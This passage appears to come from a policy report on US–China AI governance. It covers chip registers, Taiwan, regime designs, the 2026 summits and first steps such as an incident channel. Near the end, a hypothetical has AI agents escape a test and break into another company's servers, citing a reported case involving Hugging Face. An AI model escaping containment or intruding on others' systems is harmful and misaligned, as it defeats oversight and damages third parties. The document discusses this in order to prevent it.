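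Market access could provide that reason. Chip-exporting countries could offer faster licences to countries that pass a peer review and require more checks on sales to those that fail. This would resemble the FATF's grey list, and it would work best on countries that depend on American chips. It would have much less effect on China, which makes some of its own chips, and it would do nothing about gaps in the United States unless other countries were willing to impose costs on American companies. Customers would also look for gaps, as depositors did.

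These precedents apply only partly to AI. Tax authorities can learn about an account 20 months late and still collect the tax, with a penalty, but nobody can recover a dangerous model once its weights have spread. Chip movements and large rentals would need to be reported within days, as transfers of nuclear weapons were under New START.

Tax authorities also benefit from partial success. Automatic exchange cut Denmark's offshore tax gap by 70%. If an exchange of chip data had cut smuggling by the same share, about 135,000 chips would have been smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 instead of an estimated 450,000, a large gain for export controls. But the same reduction might not be enough for a treaty. If it shrank a hidden stock of 7,000 H100s to 2,100, those chips could still reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks.

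These exchanges also mostly concern private people and companies, and governments are willing to share a good deal of information about them. China, for example, does not have to disclose its army's bank accounts under the Common Reporting Standard. Similar rules could cover most commercial chips and cloud customers, but a treaty would still need the inspectors and satellites used in arms control to cover governments' secret clusters.

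## Which countries would have to take part, and where they stand

The exchange of tax data works without the United States and kept going after it lost Russia. A register of AI chips would be much less forgiving, because a few countries make or house nearly everything in it:

| Function | Countries it depends on most | Effect if they stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Recording new chips | Taiwan, and China for its own chips | No reliable list of serial numbers |
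| Cross-checking production | South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States | No outside figures for memory, materials and machines |
| Counting chips in use | The United States, then China and the Gulf states | Most of the world's capacity goes uncounted |
| Following resales | Singapore, Malaysia and other transit states | Chips disappear between export and installation |
| Identifying models | The United States, China, the EU | Investigators trace a model to its developer and get no answer |
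| Finding undeclared chips | The United States and China | No access to the likeliest hiding places, and little intelligence |

The United States matters most, since about 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is there. China's share is about 10%, so a group of all the other countries could in principle cover nine-tenths of the world's capacity. That would be excellent coverage for export control but nearly useless for a treaty that has to reassure the United States about China, because Chinese owners had at least 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of these were used for one job at 40% efficiency, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three days.

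Small countries have a lot of leverage over AI chip production. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge compares AI chips with the civilian goods that nuclear exporters control. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of those goods, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The Netherlands can stop a new chip factory by refusing to let ASML sell it machines, and Japan could do much the same by blocking sales of the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use to print circuits.

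South Korea could also supply a second count of AI chips, based on the memory they use. An H100 uses five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so six million stacks are enough for 1.2 million H100s. If packaging plants reported making only one million H100s, investigators could ask where the memory for the other 200,000 went. Factories make many kinds of chip and keep memory in stock, so this comparison would show only large gaps.

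The Gulf states have money, cheap energy and big plans for data centres, but they need foreign chips to fill them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Host countries will evidently accept reporting duties if the reward is large enough, though these reports go to the US government and not to a shared register.

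### Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, but Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations and most governments don't recognise it as a state. China claims Taiwan as its territory and objects when international bodies treat it as a country. A treaty open only to recognised states would therefore leave out the most important factories. If Taiwan signed as a state, China would almost certainly refuse to sign.

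The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still inspects nuclear material in Taiwan, even though Taiwan lost its place in the agency after the UN gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971. Taiwan had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 under its official name, the Republic of China. Inspections continued under an agreement between the agency, Taipei and Washington. The IAEA describes its relations with the Taiwanese authorities as non-governmental and lists the island as "Taiwan, China", but it publishes its conclusions about the nuclear material there.

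The register's technical body, the Taiwanese authorities and the United States could sign a similar agreement for chips. TSMC and the packaging companies would report serial numbers to an agency in Taipei, which would pass them on. The register could use whatever name for Taiwan caused the fewest objections, as trade bodies already do. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) as "Chinese Taipei", and China is a member of both.

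Taiwan worked secretly on a bomb even while inspectors were visiting under the nuclear arrangement. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States, Washington made Taipei close the programme. American leverage over Taiwan's nuclear supplies probably did as much as the inspections to end it. Washington would have less leverage over TSMC, because American companies depend on it.

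Taiwan would also have more to fear from a chip agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give TSMC's production records to China. Unmonitored plants would have to stop making AI chips, so if China could also delay the arrangements for monitoring TSMC, it might be able to close Taiwan's most valuable factories without using force.

Many Taiwanese regard the world's dependence on Taiwan's chip factories as protection against invasion, and no government in Taipei is likely to sign an agreement that gives up that protection. A more acceptable agreement would send Beijing only Taiwan's totals and the serial numbers of chips bound for China. It would also have to prevent China from using its veto to stop production.

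### Five ways to organise a regime

Proposals differ mainly in who decides and what members get in return:

- **A council led by the United States and China.** This is the design of Scher and colleagues, in which the two countries govern a coalition that everyone else may join.
- **An international agency with control over chip access.** Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would check national regulation. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries that failed its checks could not import advanced chips.
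- **An allied club.** *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discusses a smaller group of countries that would reserve leading chips for those with good oversight of cloud companies.
- **A network of national institutes.** *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models trained above a compute threshold, and could order a pause.
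- **A UN body.** Every UN member would have a say, and the organisation would probably start with reports and voluntary standards.

| Design | Reason to join | Cost of staying out | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China council | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | No chips, sanctions, visa bans | Two countries decide for everyone, and either can block action |
| Agency with chip access | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | No advanced chips | Little hold over countries that make their own |
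| Allied club | Chips and easier licences | Stricter export checks | Leaves China out and may push others towards it |
| Network of institutes | Test methods and expert help | Very little, unless a treaty adds penalties | Institutes often have no power over companies |
| UN body | A voice in the rules | Almost none | No chips to withhold, and no seat for Taiwan |

Scher and colleagues put the United States and China first because a halt without both wouldn't last. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, someone elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. The six-month estimate may already be too high, since Chinese models released in 2026 came closer to the American ones than many people in Silicon Valley expected.

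This is in theory the strongest design, because few countries could resist the United States and China acting together, but it is also the most vulnerable to a dispute between them. Scher and colleagues would let the council admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. South Korea and the Netherlands have such leverage and could ask for seats in return for their cooperation, though the draft doesn't guarantee them any.

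Belfield's route is slower. Governments would first test frontier models together, then agree on safeguards at AI summits, then let the agency monitor compliance, and then try inspecting data centres. The chip agreement would develop in parallel, starting with a number for each chip and a registry. Later stages would add records of ownership changes, random audits and security features in the chips. A country that wanted advanced chips would pass a law on frontier AI and let the agency check how the law worked. It could keep importing the chips as long as it passed those checks.

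The reward of more chips is much more attractive to Saudi Arabia than to China. Beijing turned away Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025. When Washington was ready to allow sales of the better H200, the US trade representative said China would decide whether its companies could buy them, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). A government that refuses chips to help its own manufacturers won't open its data centres to get more. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on more computing power, and accepts that much better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case.

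The members of an allied club could begin quickly. *Governing Through the Cloud* uses the Financial Action Task Force as a model for sharing information and aligning enforcement. But it warns that tying chip access to membership carries significant risks and needs more study. One obvious risk is that excluded countries would buy Chinese chips and rent computing from Chinese cloud companies, which the club couldn't track.

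A network of institutes would be less threatening, and it could build on an existing international network. In 2024, Belfield counted institutes in ten countries and the EU's AI Office as members. China and Taiwan were not members, and Singapore was the only member among the main resale countries.

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also shows how little authority such bodies can have. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing on the US-China AI talks, says CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. But CAISI can't license a model or stop its release, and it tests models only by agreement with their developers. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. An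 institute in that position couldn't order a foreign developer to stop training, even if the treaty said it could.

A UN body would most help countries that have no frontier developers and few chips, which have reason to worry about being shut out. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which may have encouraged other governments to look at Chinese open models instead. Asia Times reports that China has been courting such countries and signed AI partnerships with 28 of them, mostly in the developing world, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026.

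But the UN can't offer or withhold chips. A neutral private body could also keep the register. *OHGOOD* proposes an international non-profit that would record AI chips and their owners. Small countries might trust it more than an American list, but it would depend just as much on governments to make companies report.

A club of allies seems best for export control, and a club that works with national institutes seems best for overseeing developers. A treaty that limits training would need the United States and China at its centre, whatever the organisation is called. It would probably also need some of Belfield's rewards to bring in other countries.

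### What governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue under the next US president. Asia Society puts much of the blame on the delegations, which came from diplomatic and security offices without technical capacity or authority over frontier models. Presidents Biden and Xi did agree later in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

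Presidents Trump and Xi reopened the subject in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that they had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no agenda and did not mention exchanging data. The US government initially did not publish a matching statement, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the talks would look for ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported.

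The September summit in Washington produced more definite results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents. The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue isn't limited to the far more capable systems that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

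China's one-page statement also mentioned the incident channel and scheduled AI talks for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel is the year's only new arrangement that clearly calls for the two governments to exchange information. But the White House didn't define an incident, as Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

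*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would cover methods, but he didn't say that either country would hand over test results or models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. Bessent reported the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement seems to go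 further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither side offered a way to check compliance.

In the week before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States joined eight other governments in an effort to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The members would find weak points in a supply chain more easily if they compared company records, but the article mentions no duty to do so. Pax Silica, an earlier American initiative, also aims to secure the supply chain for AI data centres.

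China has its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some in Washington see as its answer to Pax Silica. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators argue that further American restrictions will only speed up China's self-sufficiency.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel summarises research and the dialogue lets governments compare policies, so neither gives the UN a right to company records. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

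None of these agreements commits a government to share a count of its chips, a cloud customer's records or a model's hash.

### Chinese officials, scholars and AI developers

Chinese officials speak favorably about cooperation on AI safety. In July 2026 Xi called for early-warning and emergency-response systems and said that AI must always remain under human control. Former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at a security conference in Munich, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. These statements fall well short of an offer to declare chips or admit inspectors.

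In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University criticises Washington for asking to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls. She also faults Beijing for not publishing clear aims, which has let the United States shape much of the agenda. She lists misuse by criminals and terrorists first because she thinks it offers the clearest chance of early cooperation.

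*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on risks that cross borders. It discusses ways to turn broad aims into checkable claims, and three complementary approaches to checking them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The researchers are cautious about how ready the tools are, and say that practical arrangements need more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. Private researchers can't commit either government, but the paper shows that experts from both countries can agree on this much.

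American developers have also asked for verification tools. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. Amodo builds such tools, so it has an interest in the idea. It gives examples of claims they might prove:

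- A cluster is only running finished models and isn't training new ones.
- A company is running the same model that passed its safety tests.
- A training run is using the code and data that the parties agreed.

In a related argument before the September summit, the Center for American Progress said the United States and China could give safety research time to catch up. But developers give up little by asking the government to support tools, and they would show more commitment by letting a foreign-approved device into one of their own data centres. Chipmakers have been less supportive, and the American semiconductor industry's trade association opposed compulsory location tracking.

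### Sharing data while export controls continue

Safety talks could succeed even if the United States keeps its chip controls, though some people expect them to fail unless it relaxes them. The Cold War suggests that rivals can exchange information about a danger while competing over the technology behind it. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988, while Western governments were still keeping advanced computers from the Soviet Union.

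Events in 2026 suggest the same. Xiao had advised governments not to impose new restrictions just before talks, but Washington announced tighter limits on Chinese access to AI chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The limits took effect on the day of the meeting, which went ahead anyway. The September agreement on an incident channel also came less than three weeks after American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models.

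These are weak tests, because neither side had to give up anything valuable. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks technical work would suffer. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that he criticises a policy memo from Anthropic for assuming that deeper safety talks could survive tighter export controls. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. That offer might interest Beijing if it included chips more advanced than the H20, but the United States would give up its lead in hardware before it knew whether the pact worked.

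*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends limiting the talks to technical practices and keeping export controls out of them. This may be hard to do. According to an analysis from Fudan University, trade negotiators on both sides have been coordinating the AI agenda, and the dialogue is likely to lean towards export controls and other trade issues.

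How far the two can be separated depends on what data is shared. Countries can warn each other about a runaway AI system without disclosing where its chips came from, but a chip register would disclose that. If China declared its smuggled chips with their serial numbers, American officials could trace each one to its first buyer and work out who had smuggled it. China would therefore have to either make a false declaration or give the United States evidence for hundreds of prosecutions and sanctions.

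One solution is an amnesty, in which the United States would promise not to use the register against anyone over chips that China declared by a certain date. Chips that turned up later would get no protection. Tax authorities have made similar offers to people with undeclared accounts abroad. Congress would probably oppose the amnesty because it would reward successful smuggling. But without a limit like this on how governments use the data, China would have a strong reason to leave the smuggled chips out, and the treaty would start with a false count.

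The claim that rivals can share data while export controls continue is therefore convincing for incident warnings and test methods, and plausible for national totals. Rivals would need a separate agreement about smuggled chips before they could share lists of serial numbers.

### Possible first steps

Governments don't have to begin with the chip register. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, compared nine policy areas to see where international cooperation would help most. They considered four things:

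- whether harm crosses borders
- whether companies could move to escape national rules
- whether some countries lack the capacity to regulate alone
- whether national systems have to work together

They found strong benefits for model testing, incident monitoring and oversight of compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution.

This makes sense for ordinary regulation. A customer can switch to a cloud company in another country within a day, so national rules on cloud companies leak badly, while the few countries that make chips can already control much of the supply themselves. It doesn't remove the need for a chip register under a treaty, because cloud records miss developers' own chips and hidden clusters. But it does suggest an order in which to start:

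1. **Make the incident channel work.** Xiao suggests that relevant agencies begin by naming emergency contact points. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add shared definitions, rules for notification and a joint review after each incident. They take as a model the agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss encounters at sea.
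2. **Compare test methods.** Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited exchanges on how to test for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control. Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear misuse would be easier to discuss than cyberattacks, because neither country wants such abilities to spread and each suspects the other of hacking.
3. **Test verification equipment together.** Amodo is building a pilot system that re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat its equipment and publish the results. American and Chinese engineers could attack the same devices in a third country, using a model with no secrets in it.
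4. **Match cloud records among willing countries.** The United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Malaysia could begin with a common company identifier and totals for the largest customers. Taiwan could join under a separate agreement, and China could join later if it accepted the same duties.
5. **Exchange figures for the largest sites.** The two powers could each declare the capacity of data centres above 50,000 H100-equivalents, without serial numbers. Satellites can already find sites this big. A limit of 100,000 would miss Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which has an estimated 78,000.

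The first step could prevent harm if, for example, an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Alibaba's servers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. An American duty officer could message the Chinese contact point within hours to explain that the intrusion came from a failed test, list the internet addresses the agents were using and describe how to block them. China would still want proof, and the developer's logs could provide some of it.

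Such a message doesn't require a treaty, but someone in Washington has to know about the incident and have permission to report it. Asia Society finds that neither government has an institution with both technical knowledge of frontier models and the authority to act on it. In the United States, CAISI has the technical knowledge, security agencies hold much of the authority, and the Treasury leads the talks. China divides the work among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army. Each country could start by choosing an office to handle messages from the other.
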